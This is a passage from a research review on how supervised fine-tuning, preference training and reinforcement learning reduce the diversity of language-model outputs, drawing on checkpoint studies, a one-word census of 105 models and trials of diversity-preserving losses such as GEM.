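Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind. They sampled 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line and six from RL-Zero, the versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction-following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. They removed Think's reasoning traces and scored only its final answers.

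The table shows changes in semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance and averaged over the 15 tasks. All figures are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so sixteen answers to one prompt amounted to fewer than two distinct ones. On GSM8K the Vendi score was 1.3.

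Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the training data. Think learned from the answers of two teacher models, while Instruct's data came from several sources. They conclude that the mix of data determines when and how sharply a model loses diversity, but not its final level of diversity, which was about the same in both lines. They advise developers who value diversity to collect answers from many models with different training.

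The 38-point loss in the table for Instruct after SFT combines a fall of 62 points with a later gain of 24. Instruct's developers started from the Think checkpoint after SFT, which had 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and trained it further on the Instruct data. Diversity then rose to 62 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that this recovery may partly reflect a general effect of retraining a narrowed model. Nobody has published a checkpoint of the base model trained directly on the Instruct data, so the loss from that data alone could be larger or smaller than 38 points.

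The two datasets also differ in many ways besides the number of teachers. Instruct's data had no reasoning traces, far less mathematics and more tool use. It may also have had fewer teachers than Karouzos and colleagues list. They include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but Olmo 3's developers had replaced the two older models' answers with answers from GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues studied the datasets as the developers had made them and did not vary one feature at a time. Models wrote most of the answers for both lines, so the comparison also cannot show whether human-written answers would have preserved more variety.

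DPO removed 37 per cent of the diversity remaining in Instruct, but only about 11 per cent of that remaining in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's preferred and rejected answers were both already close to its usual answer, so DPO had little difference between them to learn from. But Instruct's preference data also included multi-turn conversations and pairs ranked by a GPT judge, which could have caused some of the extra loss. On a few mathematics and code tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

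Reinforcement learning then raised Think's diversity a little and lowered Instruct's, although both lines used the same method without a KL penalty. On GSM8K, Instruct's loss at this stage equalled 37 per cent of the base model's diversity, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without the penalty can restore answers that earlier stages suppressed. The evidence is weak because only one of the two lines gained diversity and each line is a single training run.

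RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but also much of its unreliability. The six versions solved between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. Their stories won about half of comparisons with the base model's, as expected if training had not changed them. Diversity depended somewhat on the kind of reward. The version rewarded for following precise instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, while the one rewarded when code passed its tests kept 88 per cent. These results show that reinforcement learning can preserve diversity, but they do not show that a model can become as good as Think without losing any.

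The losses were largest where people most often want a range of answers. Think lost 78 per cent of its diversity on PRISM, which includes contested questions, compared with an average of 62 per cent at SFT. On story prompts, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct, yet a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The judge compared stories in pairs, so the comparison did not penalise a model for writing nearly the same story sixteen times.

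### Answers without the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's reasoning leads every attempt to the same conclusion, in which case a user could recover the lost variety by turning the reasoning off. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that Think answered without reasoning first.

Diversity did not recover at any of the three stages. On the instruction-following test IFEval, embedding distance rose by 0.025, after training had reduced it by 0.153. On story writing it rose by 0.046, which may mean that the reasoning imposes a plan on each story. Accuracy fell by 8 points on IFEval, 18 on GSM8K and 32 on the harder geometry problems. The extra mistakes should have made the answers look more varied, so the lack of recovery is strong evidence that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights.

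Think was never trained to answer without reasoning, so the test does not show how a model trained to do so would behave. The test also does not measure the variety of the reasoning itself, so sixteen different arguments that end in the same two-sentence answer would look nearly identical in this study.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. To separate lost mistakes from lost alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks on which a program can check the answers. They calculated embedding distance twice, once over all sixteen answers to a prompt (Dₐ) and once over the correct ones only (D_c), where there were at least two. The part of the loss that reflects narrowing among correct answers is then

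(fall in D_c) / (fall in Dₐ).

Suppose training lowers Dₐ from 0.40 to 0.20 and D_c from 0.30 to 0.18. These are drops of 0.20 and 0.12, so 60 per cent of the lost diversity came from correct answers becoming more alike and the rest came from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
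| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The loss of diversity seems to have mattered on IFEval but not on HumanEval. An IFEval-style instruction such as "write about spring without using commas" has many good answers, and post-trained models gave a much narrower range of them. On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety consisted of programs that did not work.

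The HumanEval figure may understate the narrowing, since text embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs, Think's HumanEval solutions differed by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correct solutions from the base model and RL-Zero averaged 0.89, but this was measured on MBPP, so the figures are not directly comparable. IFEval and HumanEval also overlap with Olmo 3's training data, although Karouzos and colleagues found similar patterns on tasks with little overlap.

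The Vendi score also shows less diversity after post-training. The base model got about 8.5 of sixteen answers correct, and those correct answers had a score of about 1.7 effective answers. Think and Instruct scored between 1.3 and 1.6 on most tasks. The real difference is probably larger, because the score tends to rise with the number of items and the post-trained models had more correct answers (about fifteen on GSM8K). Think kept more variety among its correct answers than Instruct did.

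This narrowing affects majority voting, in which a developer samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Voting doesn't help a model that always gives the same answer. It works when correct attempts agree and wrong attempts differ from one another. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 per cent of the time, the right one will usually win a vote of sixteen.

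Voting over sixteen attempts raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points for the base model, 22 to 26 points for the RL-Zero versions and 0.4 points for Think. Think had little room to improve, because its single attempts were already right 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the base model with voting. The comparison is fairer on a set of algebra problems where Think without its reasoning and RL-Zero trained on mathematics were each right about 49 per cent of the time. RL-Zero's correct answers there were twice as diverse as Think's, and it gained 15 points from voting, while Think gained 7.

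Narrow output also limits the benefit of repeated attempts when a program can identify the successful ones. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on one attempt (87.7 per cent against 81.2) but fewer within sixteen (95.7 against 98.2). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, voting made every model worse. When a model's most common answer is the misconception, voting selects it more often than a single attempt does.

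### One-word answers and the word "serendipity"

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers and counted exact matches, which avoided the need for embeddings. Most of the 96 prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh found the most common answer to each prompt among 105 released models and measured how often open checkpoints gave that answer at each stage. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 20 times.

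The table gives the share of answers that matched the most common one. The figures in brackets are the entropy of the checkpoint's own answers, in bits.

| Stage | Olmo 3.1 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 (3.19) | 0.25 (3.04) | 0.05 (3.92) |
| SFT | 0.54 (1.35) | 0.37 (1.87) | 0.22 (2.93) |
| DPO | 0.58 (1.15) | 0.43 (1.49) | 0.19 (2.88) |
| RL | 0.57 (1.09) | 0.42 (1.43) | 0.18 (3.00) |

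SFT caused the largest change in all three models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, it reduced the entropy from the equivalent of about nine equally likely answers to about two and a half, nearly 90 per cent of the total fall in entropy. Later stages moved both Olmo models slightly closer to the common answers and moved Tülu 3 slightly away from them.

Some of the change at SFT comes from learning to reply with one sensible word. To exclude this effect, Parikh compared the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to about six of the released models' most common answers to each prompt, which required no sampling. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance, and SFT did not raise that figure. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT did raise the most common answer's share of the candidates' total probability, from 0.44 to 0.58. The base model's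 preferences thus largely matched those of released assistants before post-training, and SFT strengthened them. However, the test covers only a short list of candidates, and a base model may give a higher probability to another word.

Released models answer the prompt "Pick a word" with "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The Olmo 3.1 32B base model never gave that word in 199 valid answers. After SFT, it was the model's most common answer, at 27 of 198 (14 per cent). DPO reduced its share to 7 per cent, and reinforcement learning to 2 per cent.

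Parikh searched the SFT data for a possible source. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, about one in 5,400. But some of the tool-use examples feature an invented tool that returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. Models wrote most of these exchanges, so a plausible explanation is that a model asked to invent a random word wrote the one it produces most often, and the student learned it from these examples.

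This would be a small case of popularity bias passing from a generator to its student. The evidence is only a correlation, and Parikh proposes testing the link by training models with and without those examples. Two results suggest the examples are at most part of the explanation. Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 never gave the word in 50 attempts at any stage, which would be very unlikely if they produced it as often as the larger model did after SFT. The finished 32B model gives it 2 per cent of the time, far below the rate among released models, so something else in other developers' training must also favour the word.

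### Random numbers at each stage

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied how SFT changes a model's response to the wording of a prompt. They tested Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 on fifteen tasks with a fixed set of valid answers, such as rolling a die or choosing a random digit. They started the model's reply with one of 100 phrases, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers after each phrase.

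The base models' choices depended heavily on the opening phrase. One phrase led to a clear preference for 7 and another to a preference for 1. After SFT, all the phrases produced nearly the same distribution. The researchers compare this to crystallisation, in which a disordered liquid takes on the structure of a small seed crystal. To find a seed, they chose whichever of the base model's 100 distributions was closest, on average, to those of the SFT model. To measure the collapse, they divided the largest distance between the seed and any SFT distribution by the largest distance between the seed and any base distribution. The ratio dropped sharply at SFT.

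DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated the answers further. Samanta and colleagues took the options that together held at least 90 per cent of the seed's probability and measured how much probability other distributions gave to the same options. By the final stage, that probability was 1.43 times the base model's average for Olmo 2 and 1.28 times for Tülu 3. If the base model's phrases gave those options 60 per cent of the probability on average, the finished Olmo 2 would give them about 86 per cent. The exception was choosing a number from 1 to 500, where probability did not concentrate on the seed's options.

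The loss of sensitivity to wording is clear and large. The claim that SFT selects a distribution already in the base model has weaker support, because the researchers chose the seed after seeing the result of SFT. With 100 candidates and only ten digits, one candidate is likely to be fairly close to almost any plausible result. A stronger test would predict the seed before SFT, which Samanta and colleagues suggest as future work.

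They also found that a seed from Olmo 2's base model could predict where SFT would take Tülu 3. They think this suggests that the outcome depends on the task and on language data in general. But both pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI, and similar SFT data could also explain the agreement. For open-ended tasks, such as naming a random colour, the 100 phrases did not reveal a seed.

### The dispute over which stage is responsible

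Researchers have attributed the loss of diversity to different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that found the steepest loss at DPO in story writing, at the reward-based stage in creative tasks and at SFT in reasoning. The more recent studies of open checkpoints mostly point to SFT, though one clearly contradicts this.

Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. After SFT, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and later stages raised it only modestly. The ranking of prompts by answer similarity also changed little, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next. These results show that output can be narrow without DPO. The comparison left out the base models, so it can't measure how much variety SFT removed.

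Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the collapse in diversity to DPO rather than SFT. Liu sampled ten answers to each factual question and counted how often all ten fell into one cluster of similar wording. For Zephyr, this happened on no questions with the base model, 1.5 per cent after SFT and 4.0 per cent after DPO. The average entropy per token also fell more at DPO (from 1.06 to 0.78 nats) than at SFT (from 1.18 to 1.06). Liu also cites the *Verbalized Sampling* paper, in which a diversity score dropped from 20.8 to 10.8 per cent after DPO.

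The choice of measure can explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the most common answer to a question has a probability of 30 per cent in the base model, 75 per cent after SFT and 90 per cent after DPO. The largest increase happens at SFT. But the chance that ten samples all give that answer is almost zero in the base model, 0.75¹⁰ or about 6 per cent after SFT, and 0.9¹⁰ or about 35 per cent after DPO. If diversity is measured by complete agreement, most of the loss therefore appears at DPO. Liu's clusters also depend on shared wording, so ten paraphrases of one answer may not count as a collapse.

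Diversity also depends on the training recipe. Tülu 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, yet Liu found complete agreement on only 0.5 per cent of questions. DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Olmo 3's Instruct line but only 4 from Think, so its effect seems to depend on the preference pairs and on how much variety remains after SFT. A stage that removes little diversity in one pipeline may therefore remove more in another.

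Later training stages can affect similarity between models more than variety within one model. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers by Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 to the same open-ended prompts. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Preference training (DPO) thus reduced the distance in content by about a third. Over the same stages, the models became less alike in how they opened and closed their answers and in whether they used headings.

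Qiu and colleagues gave the base models three example answers to imitate and treated the base models only as a rough reference, so the study's figures don't show how much the models had converged at SFT. The results also differ from the census, in which DPO moved Tülu 3 slightly away from the most common one-word answers. A one-word answer leaves no room for the choices of content that preference training affects in a longer reply.

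### Whether SFT creates the narrowing or reveals it

Even if most of the diversity loss happens during SFT, the preferences that emerge may already be present in the base model. Fortier and colleagues argue that they are, partly because an assistant-style opening narrows the range of metaphors a base model produces, without any further training. Parikh's ranking test supports this view, since the released assistants' top-ranked answers were usually also the base models' top-ranked answers.

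The word "serendipity" is evidence for the opposite view. It appeared in none of the base model's 199 answers, so its rate there was probably below 1.5 per cent, yet it became the most common answer after SFT. The two Olmo 3 lines also support this view. Further training on different data raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level, so the amount of narrowing is not fixed before post-training, whatever caused the recovery.

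In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a controlled experiment that tested more directly whether training can override a model's initial preferences. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

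All three methods made the trained side dominant, even when the model had initially favoured the other side. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions well before finishing the first pass through the data. The preference carried over to topics absent from training and to answers in the models' own words. Copies of the same model ended up on opposite sides, so their initial preferences cannot have determined the result.

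This is consistent with the experiment in which a single sandwich metaphor had almost no effect. Dierking and colleagues used training data in which every example favoured the same side, and they gave the model both answers from the start, so it only had to learn which one to choose. At least one of their models, GPT-4.1 mini, was also a finished assistant rather than a base model. Together, the two experiments suggest that whether training data can override an existing preference depends on how much data there is and how consistent it is. A large dataset written by one or two teachers is closer to the data Dierking and colleagues used.

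The base model's preferences therefore seem to predict well which answer will dominate when the SFT data contains no strong pattern. How much that answer displaces the others depends more on training than on these preferences.

Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models could still give the other answer when the prompt described the opposite value and told them to answer accordingly. The models did this well before training but steadily worse as training went on, until they often chose the trained side whichever one the prompt named. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested value. Refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share. Training that makes a behaviour rare can therefore also make it harder to obtain by asking, and a test of default answers would not detect this. Further training on questions that asked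 only which answer expressed which value restored much of the ability, while the models' default answers stayed mostly the same.

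## Surveys of released models

Most developers of widely used assistants keep their training data and intermediate checkpoints private. Researchers can still send the finished models identical prompts and compare the answers. Such surveys cover far more models than the checkpoint studies do, but they measure only the end result of training.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 70 models in *Artificial Hivemind*, using requests that have many good answers. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

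The researchers found 26,070 open-ended requests in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and ran their main tests on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For each model and request, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answers. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

They also tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely tokens according to the model's confidence, at a temperature of 2. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61 per cent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

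Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The average for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o was 0.81, and both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when describing a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page, though this is less surprising because they come from the same developer.

Jiang and colleagues list shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data as possible explanations, but they did not test either. They also warn that developers who combine several teacher models may get less variety than they expect. The experiment on preference data described earlier supports this, since a student model learned hardly more about minority values from candidate replies by 21 models than from samples of one model.

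The survey also tested reward models and model judges by comparing their scores for 750 answers with the average ratings from 25 people per answer. The scores correlated less with people's ratings among answers of similar quality and among answers that people disagreed about. Training on such scores could favour one of several equally good answers. However, part of the drop for answers of similar quality is expected, because a correlation shrinks when the answers cover a narrower range of quality, even if the judge is just as accurate.

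### A stricter baseline

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request would be more alike than answers to unrelated requests, whoever wrote them. An unrelated pair could consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

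Their stricter baseline uses pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They found these pairs in the original answers of 43 of the models. For 50 requests, they clustered the answers' embeddings and paired answers from different clusters. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of each answer. The last row of the table gives Jiang and colleagues' figures for min-p sampling.

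| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 (%) | Above 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05 |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 54 | 20 |
| Same request, different ideas (clustered) | 0.72 | 61 | 32 |
| Same request and same model, any ideas | – | 81 | 61 |

Much, but not all, of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Pairs from the original survey exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

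By a rough calculation, around half of the pairs, or more, would repeat an idea. Let s be the share of such pairs, and suppose that all of them pass 0.8, as do 20 per cent of the others. Then s + 0.20(1 − s) = 0.61, so s is about 0.51. Using the clustering figure of 32 per cent instead of 20 gives about 0.43. If some same-idea pairs fall below 0.8, s must be higher.

This estimate is uncertain because the two sets of figures come from different models and requests. Two answers from the same model may also share a style that makes their ideas seem more similar than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated requests are barely more similar when they come from the same model, but they could not rule out a larger effect within one topic.

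They also re-examined the original paper's main example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Of the 2,150 original answers they obtained, 90 per cent used a river and only 3 per cent used weaving. They asked 15 other models for 750 new metaphors, and 81 per cent of those used a river. The new metaphors also included 36 other images, such as a sculptor and a pickpocket, most of which appeared in fewer than seven answers.

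Some of that tail came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85 per cent compared time to a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so the example exaggerates how narrow models usually are.

Another of the original findings was that the 50 most similar answers to each request came, on average, from about eight of the 25 models. That number would be one if every model's answers were distinctive, and about 22 if nothing distinguished the models. Nobody knows what number to expect from 25 independent writers.

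The main weakness of this evidence is that it lacks comparable human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that keeps doing so may be copying human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but did not use them because they suspected that models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish the effect, though they do not claim that models give varied answers.

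### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh's *One-Word Census*, the source of the one-word checkpoint results above, avoids the problem with embeddings by counting exact matches. The revised version of October 2026 covers 105 released models from more than 20 developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Nearly all the models answered each of the 96 prompts eight times. After merging plurals and spelling variants, Parikh had 78,348 valid answers.

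In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of answers. Oak accounted for 95 per cent of trees and hammer for 95 per cent of tools. In the median category, the most common answer had a 58 per cent share, and honesty, the most common virtue, had only 23 per cent. Small models did not cause the concentration, since the most common answer had a slightly larger share among the 87 models from major developers than in the whole panel.

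The instruction to use one word did not cause the pattern either. When Parikh removed it, oak was still the first tree named in 95 per cent of replies. However, the instruction did change the answer for painters, from Vincent van Gogh to Picasso.

Models did not simply choose the most common word in written English. In only 14 categories, the modal answer was also the word that people write most often among the models' answers. If models had picked from those answers in proportion to how often people write each word, the modal answer would have made up 12 per cent of responses on average, instead of 63. However, this test uses overall word counts, and people may write "oak" more often than its overall frequency suggests when they need an example of a tree.

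To score each model, Parikh calculated how surprising its answers were given everyone else's. The surprisal of an answer a is

s(a) = −log₂[(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)],

where n(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers and V is the number of different answers in the category. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave.

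Suppose the other 104 models give 832 tree names, 790 of them "oak", and the category contains 20 different answers. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/852), or 0.11 bits. A tree that no other model named scores −log₂(1/852), or 9.73 bits. A model that outputs "oak" seven times and the unique answer once averages 1.31 bits.

Average scores across all categories ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. Models that developers or hobbyists had tuned to play characters averaged 2.50, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading US developers and 1.59 for those from Chinese developers. Twenty-seven models gave only answers that at least one other model also gave.

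A model can score high by differing from other models even if its own answers vary little. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 2.51 and avoided the most common answer more than half the time, but it repeated its unusual choices, giving only about 1.5 different answers per category in eight attempts.

### Common and rare answers among people and models

Parikh could compare the models with people for 20 of the categories, because psychologists had asked US students in the early 2000s to list members of each category and recorded what each student wrote first. The most common answer's share averaged 69 per cent among models and 36 per cent among people, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, 31 per cent of people listed oak first.

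People listed several items, while models gave only one. Parikh also sampled each model eight times, while each person contributed only their first answer. The models' answers were still less varied than people's when each model got a single vote for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer got 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of the people's. The entropy of the models' votes was equivalent to that of 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for the people's.

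The students were a narrow group, so a broader population would probably have given more varied answers. Their shared background made their answers less varied than the models' in only one category, countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States and the models named it twice in 820 answers.

Some answers are much rarer from models than from people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 per cent of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers, compared with about 116 expected at the human rate. Tomato made up 11 per cent of people's vegetable answers and 0.2 per cent of the models'. Tomato may be rare because it is botanically a fruit, but that does not explain why orange is rare. Models can certainly classify an orange as a fruit, so the shortfall is in how often they name it unprompted.

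When models gave something other than the most common answer, they usually gave the same alternative. Mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and mango made up 77 per cent of the fruit answers other than apple. Someone who consults several assistants to find a less obvious answer will therefore often get the same second choice.

Asking for something unusual increased diversity only a little. In an earlier version of the census with 44 models, asking for "an unusual fruit" produced twelve different fruits, compared with four for the plain request. But durian made up 44 per cent of the answers and rambutan 34 per cent, so the models were still mostly giving typical examples of an unusual fruit.

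Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar limit with metaphors. Their most effective rewordings of the prompt, one of which cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The rewordings also roughly doubled the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify, so the change in the number of ideas is uncertain.

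### DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2

If synthetic data pushes models towards common answers, models trained on more of it should have lower surprisal scores. Two DeepSeek models seem to offer a good test because they descend from the same base model, V3. Parikh describes v3-0324, from March 2025, as a chat model changed mainly by training on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and suggests that it shows the effect of training on a related model's outputs. The later v3.2 gave far more unusual answers.

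| | v3-0324 | v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal at temperature 1 (bits) | 1.61 | 3.23 |
| Surprisal at temperature 0 (bits) | 1.48 | 2.03 |
| Categories with eight identical answers, out of 96 | 35 | 7 |
| Answers that no other model gave | 0% | 8% |

About two thirds of the gap disappears at a temperature of 0, when a model should always choose its most likely token. Most of the gap therefore comes from how widely v3.2 spreads its probability, rather than from which token it ranks first. An earlier run with both models on the same host gave a similar gap, so different servers do not explain it.

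DeepSeek's documents weaken the comparison. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes transferring reasoning from an R1 model into the original V3, months before v3-0324. This kind of synthetic data was therefore not new in v3-0324, and the census does not include the original V3. DeepSeek's release note for v3-0324 lists improvements in reasoning, web development and tool use, but gives no details of the training data.

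The later model also differs in more than its post-training. DeepSeek trained the base model for V3.1, an intermediate version, on another 840 billion tokens and updated its chat template. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company then trained the model on about 944 billion more tokens while changing how it attends to long texts. Parikh attributes the gap in surprisal to training after the shared V3 base, but that training includes nearly 1.8 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, any part of which could have changed the model's answers.

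The post-training of v3.2, one of the most unusual models in the panel, also relied heavily on synthetic data. DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialist models from one base for subjects such as mathematics and programming, improved them with reinforcement learning and used them to generate training data for the final model. Much of the synthetic data therefore came from closely related models. In a further round of reinforcement learning, the company used 85,000 synthesised prompts for tasks that involve tools.

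This is a counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, that any substantial use of synthetic data makes a model conventional. The synthetic data may still have made v3.2's answers less varied than they would have been without it. Parikh also concludes that the rest of the training recipe must matter.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can compare how much synthetic data the company used for V3 and v3.2. In its model card for v3.2, DeepSeek (2026) states that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs by hand or automatically, and that a small part may draw on users' inputs, but it gives no proportions. *DeepSeek V3*, an entry in the OSAI Index's catalogue of how open AI models are, lists the post-training data as undocumented except for a figure of 1.5 million examples.

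### Phi-4

Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, is known for its heavy use of synthetic data, but it had the highest surprisal in the panel by a wide margin. It gave something other than the most common answer 73 per cent of the time, and 32 per cent of its answers came from no other model. Its answers were also varied, with an average of about five different ones per category in eight attempts.

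Some of this variety came from wrong answers. Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 gave and found 15 valid ones, including pectolite as a mineral and chrysanthemum as a flower. Most of the other seven did not fit the category, like "barometer" for a type of weather. If that small sample is typical, about a fifth of all Phi-4's answers were unique and valid, and about a tenth were unique and wrong.

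At a temperature of 0, Phi-4's score fell from 5.30 to 3.32, which was still the highest. Its unusual answers therefore reflect its most probable outputs as well as random sampling.

One possible explanation is that synthetic data makes a model resemble its teachers rather than models in general. If a developer uses unusual prompts, teachers or filters, the student could differ greatly from other assistants. This would be consistent with Phi-4's score, but the census does not report how much of Phi-4's post-training data was synthetic or which models generated it.

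Phi-4 may also have had less preference training than larger assistants, or it may be worse at naming category members. Models such as Hermes 4 70B and Mistral Nemo rank near it, which suggests that light or unconventional post-training matters more than whether the data is synthetic.

### Factors that vary together

Parikh found that surprisal fell steadily from one release to the next among GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models, but several recent Claude models moved away from the common answers. A steady fall would fit the idea that newer models converge because they learn from more synthetic text. However, when Parikh compared only models of similar size, the overall trend became too weak to distinguish from chance. Even a clear trend would not identify synthetic data as the cause, since developers also changed their preference training and reinforcement learning between releases.

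Related models shared more rare answers than expected from their general tendency to avoid common ones. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar model in the panel came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected by chance. Shared synthetic data could explain this similarity, but so could a shared base model or the same human-written text.

Serving settings affect the scores too. Parikh reached the models through a commercial service that passes requests to different hosts, and 47 of the 105 connections did not apply a requested temperature of 0, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Where the setting worked, it could change the ranking. WizardLM-2, one of the community-tuned models, fell from fifth at a temperature of 1 to last at 0.

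Reasoning also had a large effect. In 25 models where users can turn it off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers by default. Two models trained on the same data could therefore score differently because one reasons before answering.

Recent flagship assistants are usually larger than older open models, have gone through more stages of post-training and are more likely to reason by default. Parikh's panel can show that the small models do not cause the overall concentration. But because these differences occur together, it can't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its developer's training methods, including the undisclosed share of synthetic data.

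## Trials of methods meant to preserve diversity

A trial can change one part of training and leave the rest alone, so it can separate causes that vary together in surveys. If variety returns, the changed part probably contributed to the loss. But a remedy can also compensate for a cause it leaves in place. For example, raising the sampling temperature makes a model's output more varied even if narrow training data caused the loss.

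### A different objective for SFT

SFT normally uses cross-entropy loss, which rewards the model only for the exact token in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that this loss removes sensible alternatives. Suppose that after "I like" a model gives "tea" a probability of 40 per cent, "music" 30, "coffee" 20 and "chess" 10, and the training sentence says "coffee". The model calculates these probabilities from a score for each token. One training step changes the scores of "tea", "music", "coffee" and "chess" in the proportions −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The steps continue until "coffee" has all the probability.

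Their alternative, GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization), in its simplest form lowers the score of only the most probable wrong token and stops once "coffee" is the most probable token. The version they tested lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to its probability raised to the power 1/β, with β set to 0.7. The changes in the example become −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, so the rarest token loses less than under cross-entropy. The push also weakens sooner. When "coffee" has reached 90 per cent and one other token has the rest, the push is 0.04 instead of 0.10.

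Li and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on model-written answers from UltraFeedback with each loss.

| | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's outputs | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval problems solved within 100 attempts (%) | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Code generation without repeated sampling (%) | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Chat win rate without repeated sampling (%) | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Average drop on six general benchmarks (points) | 1.5 | 0.3 |

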